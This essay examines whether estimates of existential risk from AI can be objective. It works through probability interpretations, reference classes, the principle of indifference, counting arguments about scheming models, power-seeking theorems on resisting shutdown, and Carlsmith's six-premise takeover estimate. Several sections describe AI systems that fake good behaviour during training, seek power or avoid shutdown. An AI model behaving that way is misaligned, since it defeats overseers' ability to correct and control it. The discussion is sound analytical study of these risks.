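# Can the probability of existential catastrophe from AI be made objective, and is worrying about it a Pascal's mugging?

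## What does it mean to give a probability of AI doom?

P(doom) is shorthand for a person's probability that artificial intelligence will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects or of its control over them. Researchers, company heads and government officials quote their p(doom) in public, and the figures cover almost the whole range from 0 to 100%. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites the computer scientists Roman Yampolskiy at 99% and Yann LeCun at effectively zero.

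Many people think these numbers are worthless. For AI to take control of the world away from humans, it must be possible to build machines that outperform people at nearly everything that brings power, someone must build them, the machines must act against human interests, and people must fail to stop them. They argue that nobody has an objective method for finding the probability of any one of these claims, let alone all of them together, so anyone who announces 5% or 50% is guessing.

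Narayanan and Kapoor make a careful version of this objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. A forecaster, they write, has only three ways to convince a sceptic: cite the record of similar past events, deduce the number from a theory, or ask for trust in personal judgement. They think all three fail for AI. They want readers to ask for the evidence behind p(doom), as any reader would if two essayists announced an 80% chance that aliens will land within ten years. They argue that these particular numbers lack support and that governments should not restrict what people do based on them, but they do not object in principle to putting a probability on an event that has never happened. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, grants that such estimates draw on some real evidence but holds that every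 one of them is partly made up.

How serious the objection is depends on which event the probability is for, what kind of probability it is, and what "objective" means.

### What counts as doom

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) separates catastrophic risks from existential ones. On its scale, a catastrophe affects roughly a tenth of the world's population or more, but humanity can recover from it, as Europe did after the Black Death killed a third of its people. Humanity cannot recover from an existential catastrophe.

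People can still disagree about which outcomes qualify. In *Quick Polls on AGI Doom*, an Effective Altruism Forum poll about artificial general intelligence, roughly 80% of 21 respondents did not count the disempowerment of humanity as doom. A commenter on the essay *Low P(x-risk) as the Bailey for Low P(doom)* describes a case in which machines leave humanity the Solar System and keep the billions of other reachable galaxies for themselves. This is an existential catastrophe by the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, but many people living comfortably on Earth would not call it doom.

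Such choices change the numbers a lot. The news site Futurism quoted Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, as giving a 10 to 20% chance of an AI takeover with many or most humans dead. Grey and Segerie list him at 46%, but that figure covers more outcomes. It was his probability that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of building powerful AI, and it was the sum of 22% for an AI takeover, 9% for extinction by other routes, such as a more destructive war, and 15% for other permanent failures, such as a lasting dystopia. Listing the 46% beside other people's percentages, without saying what each one covers, makes him look far more pessimistic about an AI takeover than he was.

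The definition of doom also changes the figure in *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, a reply to a book that treats extinction as close to guaranteed if anyone builds superintelligent AI. The reply gives a p(doom) of 2.6%, but counts only misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with what people want) killing or disempowering everyone. It puts extinction or permanent disempowerment through other uses of AI at about 8%. Someone with the same beliefs who counts both as doom would give a figure about four times as high.

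The period an estimate covers matters as much as its definition of doom. The philosopher Toby Ord's estimates in his book *The Precipice* covered the period up to 2100, as a commenter on *Stop Talking About P(Doom)* recalls, but many people who quote a p(doom) give no date. Suppose someone thinks the risk is a constant 1% a year. The total risk is then 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or a little under 10%, over ten years and about 53% over 75 years. If two journalists asked this person about different periods, one could report an optimist and the other a pessimist. Some figures are also conditional probabilities, which depend on an assumption, such as that nobody makes a serious effort at prevention. Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* warns that estimates differ in their definitions, periods and assumptions.

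The definition of doom also determines which conditions are necessary for it. A catastrophe can't be more probable than any condition that must be true for it to happen. An AI takeover requires machines that pursue goals of their own, but extinction by a pathogen that a terrorist designs with an AI system's help does not. A sceptic who shows that such machines are very unlikely has therefore shown that a takeover is very unlikely, but not that extinction from such a pathogen is.

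### Four readings of "probability"

Two people who agree on the outcome and the date may still mean different things by "probability". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) distinguishes a physical concept, an evidential concept and a concept of personal confidence. The physical concept has two versions, only one of which counts cases, so there are four readings in all.

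On the frequency reading, a probability is the share of cases in some class that turn out a certain way. If 40 of every 1,000 drivers in a city crash in a given year, the probability of a crash for that class is 4%. This reading works well for insurers, but not for events that happen only once. If someone tosses a fair coin once, the frequency of heads is either 0 or 1, and the same would hold for AI doom. The mathematician Richard von Mises accepted this consequence and thought that the phrase "probability of death", applied to a single person, "has no meaning at all for us".

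Von Mises defined probability by the frequency in an infinite sequence of trials. Taken strictly, as the Encyclopedia points out, this definition makes probability meaningless even for a group of a million or a billion people. Rejecting p(doom) on these grounds therefore means rejecting insurers' tables too.

A physical chance is a tendency of an object or a set-up that does not depend on what anyone believes. A radium atom has a roughly 0.0004 probability of decaying within a year, and would have it even if it were the only radium atom in the universe. Perhaps the present world similarly has a definite tendency to end in an AI catastrophe. If so, nobody knows how to measure it, because there is no theory of what laboratories, governments and future machines will do that is comparable to the physical theory of radioactive decay.

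Probability can also mean how strongly a body of evidence supports a claim. In a criminal case, the evidence may support one suspect's guilt far more than another's, whatever the detective feels. On this reading, "10%" is a statement about the evidence, and the person who makes it can be wrong. Philosophers disagree about whether such relations of support between evidence and claims exist. The economist John Maynard Keynes thought they did. His Cambridge critic Frank Ramsey replied that he could not perceive them and that other people disagreed about what they were. The philosopher Timothy Williamson defends evidential probability but declines to give a method for measuring it.

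The remaining reading is credence, a degree of belief expressed as a number between 0 and 1. Someone who thinks it will probably rain in Canberra this week, but would not be very surprised if it didn't, might have a credence of 0.7 in rain. Ramsey and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti made this idea precise using bets. Your credence in a claim is 0.7 if 70 cents is the price at which you would either buy or sell a bet that pays a dollar if the claim is true and nothing if it is false.

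The end of the world makes an awkward subject for a wager. During the solar eclipse of August 1999 a man in Britain placed a bet that would have paid him a million pounds if the world came to an end, and it is hard to see how he would have enjoyed the money. One repair is to ask which price a person regards as fair, whether or not she ever bets. Ramsey had a more general method that starts from preferences. Suppose a person is indifferent between getting outcome A for certain and a gamble that gives her B if X is true and C if X is false. Write u for how much she values an outcome. Her credence in X is then

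P(X) = (u(A) − u(C)) / (u(B) − u(C)).

If she values B at 100 and C at 0, and would swap the gamble for a guaranteed outcome worth 30, her credence in X is 0.3.

P(doom) is a credence. Grey and Segerie define it as a subjective probability and say there is no standard method for calculating it. Calling somebody's p(doom) subjective is therefore accurate, but it is a weak objection because a doctor's confidence in a diagnosis is subjective too. Critics need to show that nothing outside the person who states a p(doom) constrains it.

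### Four meanings of "objective"

A credence can answer to something outside the believer in at least four ways, and the word "objective" gets used for each of them:

- The credence matches a frequency. Ramsey's example was a person who takes yellow toadstools to be unwholesome. He thought the best credence for her to have about any given yellow toadstool equals the proportion of yellow toadstools that really are unwholesome.
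- The credence follows from a model that both sides accept. Two people who agree that a die is fair must both give 1/2 to an even number, even if nobody ever rolls that die.
- Everyone who reasons well from the same evidence has to arrive at the same credence. Philosophers call the claim that evidence always works like this the Uniqueness Thesis.
- A track record can test the credence, or rather the person who holds it. If it rains on about one in ten of the days for which a forecaster says "10%", her forecasts show good calibration, which is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen.

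In ordinary life, these don't always occur together. A forecaster may have an excellent record and be unable to explain how she does it. A calculation may follow correctly from an agreed model of a die and still be wrong because the die was loaded. And even if the Uniqueness Thesis is true, two people can disagree about which number their shared evidence supports, with no table of frequencies to settle it.

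The claim that "there is no objective method" may combine several objections, each of which needs its own evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor make most of them. They argue that there is no suitable class of past cases, no reliable theory, and no forecaster whose record carries over to a question like this. They also make the political demand that no government restrict its citizens based on a disputed belief that a reasonable person could reject. Meeting this demand doesn't require a single correct probability. Suppose every reasonable person put the risk somewhere between 1% and 20%, and some precaution were justified even at 1%. Then no reasonable person could reject the precaution because of their estimate of the risk, even though there would be no single correct estimate.

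### What coherence can and cannot do

Nearly everyone in this debate, including those who think credences are otherwise a personal matter, accepts that a person's credences should be coherent, meaning that they should obey the rules of probability. Certainties get 1, nothing gets less than 0, and the probability that either of two incompatible things happens is the sum of their separate probabilities.

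The usual argument for this is the Dutch book argument. A Dutch book is a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, a supplement to its entry on Bayesian epistemology, gives the simplest example. Someone has a credence of 0.51 in a claim and also 0.51 in its denial. Let the claim be that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100. She considers 51 cents a fair price for a bet that pays a dollar if the catastrophe happens, and also for a bet that pays a dollar if it doesn't. She buys both for $1.02. Exactly one of them will pay out, so she is certain to lose two cents.

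The same reasoning shows why it is incoherent to think doom more probable than one of its necessary conditions. Suppose someone assigns a probability of 0.20 to an AI takeover but only 0.10 to anyone ever building machines capable of one. She pays 20 cents for a bet that pays $1 if the takeover happens, and accepts 10 cents for a bet that requires her to pay $1 if the machines are built.

| What happens | Bet on takeover | Bet on machines | Total |
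|---|---|---|---|
| Machines and takeover | +$0.80 | −$0.90 | −$0.10 |
| Machines, no takeover | −$0.20 | −$0.90 | −$1.10 |
| No machines, so no takeover | −$0.20 | +$0.10 | −$0.10 |

She loses in every row.

The argument is weak if taken literally as a warning about losing money. The encyclopedia's main entry, also called *Dutch Book Arguments*, lists the obvious replies. An incoherent person can refuse to bet, or may never meet a bookmaker clever enough to exploit her, and if the bookmaker took the other side of every bet, she would be certain to win. Ramsey's own explanation holds up better. He said an incoherent person's choices would depend on the precise form in which someone offered her the options. The woman with two credences of 0.51 will pay $1.02 for a dollar offered as a pair of bets, but presumably no more than a dollar for a banknote. Her opinions are flawed whether or not anyone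 profits from them.

Coherence does not determine which opinions she should have instead. Credences of 0.01 in doom and 0.99 in its absence are coherent, and so are 0.90 and 0.10. By a converse of the Dutch book theorem, if her credences obey the rules, no finite set of bets at matching prices guarantees her a loss. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person could even be coherently certain that a particular sentence rules the universe. Similarly, a set of ordinary beliefs can be consistent and entirely false, as a novel can be.

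Coherence requires a person who gives doom a 20% probability to give at least 20% to every necessary condition for it. A critic can therefore challenge the estimate by attacking whichever of those probabilities looks hardest to defend.

### Why the number matters

People ask for a p(doom) because they want to decide something, and the standard way to combine probabilities with stakes is to calculate expected value. An option's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a town can spend $2 million on a barrier that would certainly prevent a flood from doing $50 million of damage. If the probability of a flood is 10%, going without the barrier has an expected cost of $5 million, so the town should build it. If the probability is 1%, the expected cost is $500,000, so the town should not. The break-even probability is 4%, so if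 one engineer says 1% and another says 10%, whether the town should build depends on which engineer is right.

If the flood would instead do $50 billion of damage, the break-even probability falls to 0.004%, and both engineers favour the barrier despite their disagreement. Expected value appeals to people who worry about extinction because high enough stakes can settle a decision in this way, but that also alarms their critics. Narayanan and Kapoor say that with billions of lives at stake, even a 1% risk would seem to justify drastic measures, such as stopping AI development, so they want to know where the 1% came from.

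Pascal's mugging is an extreme case of this pattern. A stranger asks for your wallet and promises an enormous but finite reward in return. If your probability that he will keep his promise shrinks more slowly than the reward he names grows, then handing over the wallet has the higher expected value once the reward is large enough, even though that seems absurd.

People who compare concern about AI doom to Pascal's mugging often confuse two complaints, that the probability is tiny and that nobody can say what it is. A lottery ticket's chance of winning the jackpot is tiny, but anyone can calculate it from the rules. Nobody can say what the probability of heads is for a badly bent coin before tossing it, yet nobody assumes it must be tiny. When Lina Khan chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, she gave her p(doom) as 15% and considered herself an optimist. She may have had no good grounds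 for that figure, but 15% is only slightly less than the chance of rolling a six on a die.

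## Can past cases, a theory or pure logic fix the number?

Someone who wanted a stronger basis for Khan's 15% could look for past cases to count or a theory from which to calculate the number. If they found neither, they might still hope to work out by logic alone how to divide belief fairly among possibilities that nobody understands.

### The missing reference class

An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the crashes of similar drivers, who are called the reference class. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (July 2024), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI doom has no reference class because nothing like it has happened before.

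Choosing a reference class always takes some judgement. A driver can be classed with people in her city, people her age or people with her make of car, and these classes have different crash rates. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the choice might move the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. Choosing a class is harder for political events. In 2015, a Greek exit from the eurozone would have been the first by any country, but the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock pointed out that a forecaster could also treat it as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor think extinction by AI is far more unusual than any of Tetlock's examples. They discuss three classes that people have proposed for it.

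One possible reference class is animal species. If a typical species lasts a million years, it has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying out in any given century, and someone could take this as a first estimate for humans. But none of those species invented the thing that killed it. A critic might therefore prefer a narrower class, such as the human species that met *Homo sapiens*. All of them, including the Neanderthals, are extinct, so the rate is 100%. The estimate goes from 0.01% to 100% depending on whether advanced AI is more like the ordinary hazards of nature or more like a rival species, which is a large part of what people are arguing about.

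Another class is past economic transformations, such as the industrial revolution. These may show how quickly a new technology spreads and whose jobs disappear. There have been very few of them, and people stayed in charge throughout because machines like the steam engine cannot make plans. Humanity survived them all, so the frequency of extinction in this class is zero, but that is little reassurance if none of them could have ended in extinction.

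Accidents that kill many people are more common, and some involved complicated technology that its operators did not fully understand. But all of them left survivors, so using them to estimate the probability of extinction requires extrapolating from smaller disasters to one that kills everyone.

The blogger titotal tried this with much better data than anyone has about AI. Researchers had listed more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years and found that the death tolls followed a power law, which means that each time the death toll goes up tenfold, the probability of an attack at least that deadly falls by a constant factor. If that pattern holds all the way up to the whole human population, the probability that a terrorist attack causes extinction in the next 50 years is 3 in a billion.

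Titotal advises readers not to take this number very seriously. The data cover three orders of magnitude, and the extrapolation covers another seven. The exponent of the power law also varied between 1.5 and 3 during the period, and over seven orders of magnitude that range changes the answer by a factor of about 30 billion. The same method would be even less useful for AI, because AI systems have caused too few deaths for anyone to fit a line, and those deaths involve existing systems rather than the future ones people worry about.

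Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that forecasters can't learn from any of the three classes whether superintelligent AI is possible or whether people would lose control of it, which are the main things they need to know. They accept that past accidents and breakthroughs can offer lessons, but not probabilities. This seems right, because industrial accidents are some evidence that people run dangerous machinery carelessly, but not that a machine will ever work against them.

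### Calculating the number from a theory

A forecaster without a reference class can sometimes use a theory instead. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a story in which Sherlock Holmes announces, before a stakeout, that the probability of catching the suspect is exactly two-thirds. Holmes can give an exact number because he has worked out that the suspect is searching six busts of Napoleon for a jewel hidden in one of them. He doesn't know which bust holds the jewel, but he treats everything else about the man's behaviour as predictable.

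Real cases are rarely this simple, but Narayanan and Kapoor allow one exception among existential risks, the impact of a large asteroid. Although nobody has recorded an impact that destroyed a civilisation, astronomers have observed thousands of small ones and can fit a curve showing how often impacts of a given energy happen. They can then use data from nuclear weapons tests and a few assumptions from physics to work out how much energy would throw up enough dust to darken the sky for a long time and make agriculture collapse worldwide. The height of the curve at that energy is the estimate of how often such an impact happens.

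Here is the calculation with made-up numbers. Let N(E) be the number of impacts per century with an energy of at least E, and suppose that the small impacts fit the curve

N(E) = N(E₀) × (E/E₀)⁻ᵏ.

Suppose an impact of at least one megaton happens once a century, k is 1, and a global catastrophe takes a million megatons. Catastrophic impacts are then a million times rarer than one-megaton impacts, so the risk is about one in a million per century. If k were 0.9, the risk would be about 1 in 250,000.

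This is the same kind of extrapolation as titotal's, but there is more reason to trust it. Small and large asteroids obey the same laws of motion, and those laws don't change when somebody invents a new weapon or a government falls. The estimate is objective because it can be checked against the frequency of real impacts and because it follows from a physical model that both sides accept.

Even so, the calculation only gives the chance of an impact. Titotal notes that nobody has a reliable way to estimate whether humanity would deflect the asteroid. A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay adds that asteroid risk at least has a clear baseline, which is what would happen if nobody did anything. AI risk has no comparable baseline, because if nobody did anything there would be no AI. A forecaster also can't simply assume that companies will build powerful AI without working on safety, because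 a system that does what its owner wants is a better product.

The commenter goes too far in thinking this makes probabilities of AI doom useless, because a forecaster can state how much effort she expects people to make. But her number then depends on a forecast of human behaviour, and she has no equivalent of the asteroid curve for that.

The theories people have proposed for AI are much weaker. Several works estimate how much computing power a machine with human abilities would need by assuming that it must do about as many computations as a brain, and then assuming a figure for the brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider these assumptions far shakier than those behind the asteroid estimate. Even if both assumptions were correct, they would only help estimate when someone could build such a machine, not whether people could control it.

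### The *Challenger* comparison

Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the lack of a reference class is "a matter of degree, not kind". The philosopher Huw Price makes the same point to defend worrying about AI. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), he compares AI with the Space Shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch in 1986, killing all seven people on board.

The explosion happened because the O-rings, elastic seals in the booster rockets, failed after a cold night. Roger Boisjoly and other engineers at Thiokol, the company that supplied the seals, had foreseen the problem six months earlier, and on the day before the launch they argued for hours against going ahead. Managers at NASA and Thiokol overruled them. NASA's management later told the official inquiry that it aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000. NASA's engineers told the physicist Richard Feynman that they estimated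 the risk at about 1 in 100 launches.

Price replies that the engineers, like people who worry about AI, had no large statistical trials to give them an objective probability. Shuttles had flown 24 times without losing a crew, but this was likely whether the risk was 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000, so the record could not settle the disagreement. The probability of 24 safe flights in a row was 0.99²⁴, or 79%, on the first estimate and almost 100% on the second. The figure of 1 in 100 was a judgement by people who knew the machine well, and it would have been foolish to ignore it just because no table of past disasters supported it.

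Price is right that the difference is one of degree, but it is large. As he acknowledges, Boisjoly and his colleagues had designed the system whose failure they predicted. They also had a weather forecast for the following morning. Nobody has yet designed a superintelligent machine or examined one after a test. The shuttle's later record also provided a rough check on the two figures. By the time the programme ended in 2011, crews had died on two of its 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. Estimates of the risk of human extinction can't be checked this way, because extinction can happen only once.

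The comparison does show that a probability can deserve attention without a reference class or a theory behind it. Someone who dismissed all such probabilities in January 1986 would have dismissed the engineers' estimate. Critics of p(doom) have to explain why that estimate deserved attention and the AI estimates do not. Narayanan and Kapoor's best reason is that the proposed reference classes contain no information about losing control of a machine, whereas the engineers knew a lot about seals. The engineers' estimate was based on evidence, but it was not objective in the sense of compelling agreement from everyone who looked at that evidence, since people inside one organisation differed by a factor of a thousand.

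### Dividing the possibilities equally

The principle of indifference is meant to provide a probability when people have neither data nor a theory. It assigns equal probability to possibilities when nothing favours one over another. For an ordinary die, it correctly gives each of the six faces a probability of 1/6. If it worked in general, everybody with the same evidence would arrive at the same credence, even if they had almost no evidence.

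But the answer depends on how someone lists the possibilities. In this table, the possibilities within each row are equally probable.

| Possibilities | Probability of doom |
|---|---|
| Doom; no doom | 1/2 |
| Doom; powerful AI without doom; no powerful AI | 1/3 |
| AI takeover; extinction by an AI-designed pathogen; doom from AI in some other way; powerful AI without doom; no powerful AI | 3/5 |

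The rows describe the same future, and the person writing them has the same knowledge in each. A sceptic could just as easily list 99 ways for things to turn out well and get a 1% chance of catastrophe. Nobody can coherently accept all these answers together.

Even in simple cases, it is difficult to identify one natural way of dividing the possibilities. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen imagined a factory that makes cubes with edges of any length up to one metre. If all lengths are equally likely, the probability that the next cube has an edge of no more than half a metre is 1/2. But such a cube has faces of at most a quarter of a square metre and a volume of at most an eighth of a cubic metre, so the probability is 1/4 if all areas are equally likely and 1/8 if all volumes are.

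In an essay for the blog AI Optimists, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argue that dice and coins make the principle seem more reliable than it is. Dice land on each face a sixth of the time because people make them that way. A tumbling die can point in any direction in the air, but it almost never comes to rest on a corner, as it sometimes would if every final position were equally likely.

The philosopher Michael Huemer has proposed repairing the principle by applying it only to the quantities that explain the others. If a machine in the factory sets the length of the edge, and the area and volume follow from that, then the lengths should get equal probabilities. This is sensible, but it requires knowing how the factory works. Anyone who knew which quantities explain whether AI causes a catastrophe would already have much of the theory that Narayanan and Kapoor say is missing.

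### Counting goals

A well-known argument for expecting AI systems to turn against people seems to depend on the principle of indifference. It is about scheming, which means pretending to be well behaved during training to gain power later. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines the reasons to expect scheming.

Developers train a neural network by changing it in many small steps so that it scores better on the training tasks. A model whose only goal is to do what the training rewards will score well. A model with a completely different goal can score equally well if it predicts that behaving well now will give it a chance to achieve that goal later.

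The strict counting argument starts from the claim that a model needs fairly specific goals to score well without scheming. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, since nearly all such goals give it a reason to score well. Schemers therefore outnumber non-schemers among the possible high-scoring models, so training will probably produce a schemer.

Belrose and Pope reply with a parody. Their example is a network that other researchers trained on 992 addition problems with numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible answers. A function that gets the 992 training problems right can give any answer to the other 99,999,008, so the number of these functions is

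19,999⁹⁹'⁹⁹⁹'⁰⁰⁸.

Almost all possible networks that reproduce the 992 answers are useless at addition, so someone who counted possibilities would predict that a trained network will memorise those answers and get nearly everything else wrong. In fact, such networks can solve addition problems that were not in their training data.

Neural networks can represent the useless functions. Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed this by deliberately training networks that got nearly everything right on the training data and did no better than chance on new data. Ordinary training does not produce these bad networks, although they were often close to the good ones it does produce. The number of possible networks of a given kind is therefore a poor guide to which kind training will produce.

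Carlsmith prefers a vaguer version of the argument to the strict one. There seem to be lots of ways for a model to end up as a schemer, he argues, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone has an explanation of why training would avoid it. In a comment on the AI Optimists essay, he compares this to guessing which restaurant Bob went to. If a city has 1,000 Chinese restaurants and only about 100 others, that is a reason to take seriously the idea that Bob went to a Chinese one, even if we don't think he chose at random.

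Belrose and Pope answer that the vague version would also have predicted networks that memorise and fail. That is true, but someone who had never seen a trained network could reasonably have expected many to fail on new problems, and then changed her mind when she saw the results. Those results show that training tends to produce networks that keep working on new problems. They don't settle much about scheming, because a schemer also keeps working on new problems for as long as it is pretending.

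Belrose and Pope have other reasons for doubting that schemers will appear. One is that neural networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes a little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically when it notices a subtle sign that it could escape. This is a better kind of argument because it doesn't rely on counting, and researchers can investigate how networks learn.

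Another exchange below the essay shows how hard it is to say what counting possibilities means. A commenter suggested imagining that someone writes programs by tossing a coin for each bit. A particular 10-bit program then has a probability of 1 in 1,024, and a particular 20-bit program about one in a million. Belrose objected that this hugely favours short programs and so is not indifference. The commenter answered that every bit is equally likely to be a 0 or a 1. Both are right, because giving 0 and 1 equal odds for each bit makes a particular short program likelier than a particular long one, just as spreading probability evenly over the lengths in the cube factory spreads it unevenly over the volumes.

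Carlsmith estimates a probability of about 25% that advanced, goal-directed models trained with ordinary methods will scheme, and describes this as "just pulling a number from my gut". Belrose and Pope say the probability should be "perhaps 0.1% or less". The two estimates differ by a factor of at least 250, and nobody calculated either of them. If the counting argument fails, we lose one reason to think the probability is high, but that doesn't show that it is 0.1%.

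### Theorems about power

Some researchers have tried to improve on informal counting by proving theorems. They start from instrumental convergence, the idea that some things are useful for almost any purpose. An AI system whose goal is to prove mathematical theorems and one whose goal is to make paperclips could both use money and computing power, and neither could pursue its goal once switched off. If nearly all goals give a machine a reason to seek power, perhaps it doesn't matter that nobody knows which goals future machines will have.

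Alexander Turner and colleagues published the best-known of these theorems in 2021. Roughly, it shows that for most ways of assigning rewards to the states of a simple world, an agent does best by keeping more options open. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that the theorem does not support predictions of catastrophe.

A small example shows what "most" means here. An agent can shut itself down permanently, or it can enter a room and settle in whichever of two places it likes better. There are six ways to assign the rewards 3, 2 and 1 to these three final states. Shutdown gets the highest reward in two of them, and one of the places in the room gets it in the other four, so an agent that wants the highest reward avoids shutdown in four cases out of six. If the room contained 99 places, the agent would avoid shutdown in 99% of cases.

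The mathematics is sound, but concluding that a real machine has a 99% chance of resisting shutdown requires assuming that all these ways of assigning the rewards are equally likely to describe it. This is the principle of indifference again. Thorstad shows how fragile the result is by replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states such as counting sheep. Once there, the agent can never leave. If Dreamland has eight states and the room still has two, the highest reward is in Dreamland 80% of the time, so most agents now go there and do no harm.

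If defenders of the argument accept this result, they must also accept that engineers could make machines safe by offering them a Dreamland. If they reply that an intelligent machine would see that all the states in Dreamland are much the same, they are relying on what the machine cares about rather than on the number of states. In that case, the 99 places in the room can't support a prediction merely by being numerous, either.

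Thorstad also doubts that swapping rewards describes anything that might really happen. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives the values of a robber, but that doesn't mean he could easily have been one. Nor would adding blackmail and murder to the list of options make him more likely to harm her. His values came from his upbringing, just as a machine's goals will come from its training. That training could still go badly, but the theorem doesn't show how likely that is.

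Turner himself now criticizes this style of reasoning. In a memo on his website, turntrout, he says the field of AI alignment is partly founded on "fundamentally confused ideas", disputes counting arguments for deceptive AI, and worries that people in Washington are proposing policies based on unsound arguments.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) makes the most careful attempt to draw a defensible conclusion from the theorems. He considers an agent with randomly generated goals that always chooses whatever has the highest expected value by those goals. His only assumptions about how the goals are generated are that no outcome is more likely than another to be the one the agent likes, that no set of preferences is ruled out in advance, and that the agent is not indifferent to everything. He proves that if one situation gives the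 agent every option that another does, and more, the agent is more likely to choose the situation with more options.

Real choices are rarely like that, because gaining one ability usually means giving up another. Tarsney proves that in such cases his assumptions often don't determine what the agent will do. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one situation, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the other, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the other three at 1/6 each. The table gives the best expected value two kinds of agent can achieve, where an outcome is worth 1 if the agent likes it and 0 if it does not.

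| Agent | Strike out one outcome | Raise one outcome to 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: likes three of the four outcomes | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: likes only one | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The easy-to-please agent would rather eliminate the outcome it dislikes, and the hard-to-please agent would rather boost its favourite. Someone can be neutral about which outcomes the agent likes without knowing how many it likes. If she thinks 90% of such agents are hard to please, she should expect 90% to choose the boost, and if she thinks 10% are, she should expect 10%. Tarsney concludes that no measure of power can both rank every pair of situations and predict, whatever the mix of goals, which one a random agent is more likely to choose.

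Tarsney's results are more worrying when an agent has a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Nearly every agent of the kind he describes would find such power attractive, unless it was already content or would have to give up a great deal to try for it. We can infer much less from the results about a world with many powerful rivals. He does not claim that the goals of real AI systems will be random or nearly random.

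The philosopher Dmitri Gallow also found that weak assumptions support few conclusions. Thorstad (2024) writes in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that Gallow's results support only a handful of common aims, namely keeping options open, preserving one's present goals and leaving less of the future to chance. Gallow argues that disempowering humanity might even close off options, since it would leave fewer agents to interact with. But these results can't reassure sceptics much, because the risk depends on the goals that future systems will actually have. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini point out in *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of arguments for catastrophic risk, that Gallow's negative results assume an AI system's desires are a random sample from all possible desires.

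An agent can also find power useful without being willing to take it from everyone else. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Predicting a catastrophe requires showing that machines will want power enough to disempower humanity for it, and the theorems do not show this.

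Power-seeking theorems are objective in the same way as a calculation about a fair die, because anyone who accepts the assumptions has to accept the result. People can check whether a die is fair by rolling it. But a power-seeking theorem gives a probability of catastrophe only with an added assumption about how likely different goals are, and the two sides don't agree on one.

Experiments on how training shapes goals offer some evidence about this. Bales and colleagues describe an AI system that was trained to collect virtual apples and avoid monsters. It learned to pick up shields for protection, and kept collecting them even where there were no monsters. Thorstad accepts that goals can go wrong like this, but replies that many of the examples involve very simple systems and that none involves anything close to a desire to disempower humanity. He expects such mistakes to become rarer as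 systems become more capable and train in more varied environments. If he is wrong, one of the conditions for an AI takeover becomes more probable, though nobody can yet say what the overall probability is.

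## Does splitting doom into necessary conditions make the estimate more objective?

If a forecaster can't estimate the probability of an existential catastrophe directly, she can estimate the probability of each thing that has to happen first and combine those estimates. "Will anyone be able to build such machines by 2070?" is easier to discuss than "Will AI destroy us?"

Probability theory fixes how to combine the answers. The probability that two things both happen is the probability of one of them multiplied by the conditional probability of the other, assuming that the first one happens:

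P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A).

The chance of drawing two aces in a row from a pack of 52 cards is 4/52 × 3/51, or 1 in 221. The second fraction is 3/51 because one ace has already gone. The chain rule extends this to any number of steps, as long as each probability assumes that everything before it has happened:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B).

Nobody in this debate disputes the chain rule, only the numbers that people put into it.

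### Carlsmith's six premises

Many later estimates start from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021), a report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. It concerns machines that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy and persuasion. These machines also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain by having power over people. Carlsmith asks whether they will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, and gives a credence for each of six premises, assuming the earlier ones are true.

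| Premise | Credence | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such machines | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Machines that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than machines that will, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some machines in use do seek power, and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
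| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Multiplying the probabilities of necessary conditions only gives an upper bound on the probability of doom, because the conditions could all be true without a catastrophe following. The sixth premise solves this problem, because if all six are true, the catastrophe has happened.

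A catastrophe of this kind could also happen without all six conditions being true. Someone might build a dangerous machine out of scientific curiosity when there was no strong incentive to, or release one by accident. Carlsmith therefore calls his 5% a lower bound and says he would add a percentage point or two for such cases. He leaves out catastrophes in which people use obedient machines to do terrible things.

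The 65% is his own forecast of progress in AI, informed by other research at Open Philanthropy and by expert opinion, and he says he hasn't thought very much about the 95%. When he gave all the premises optimistic or pessimistic values, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

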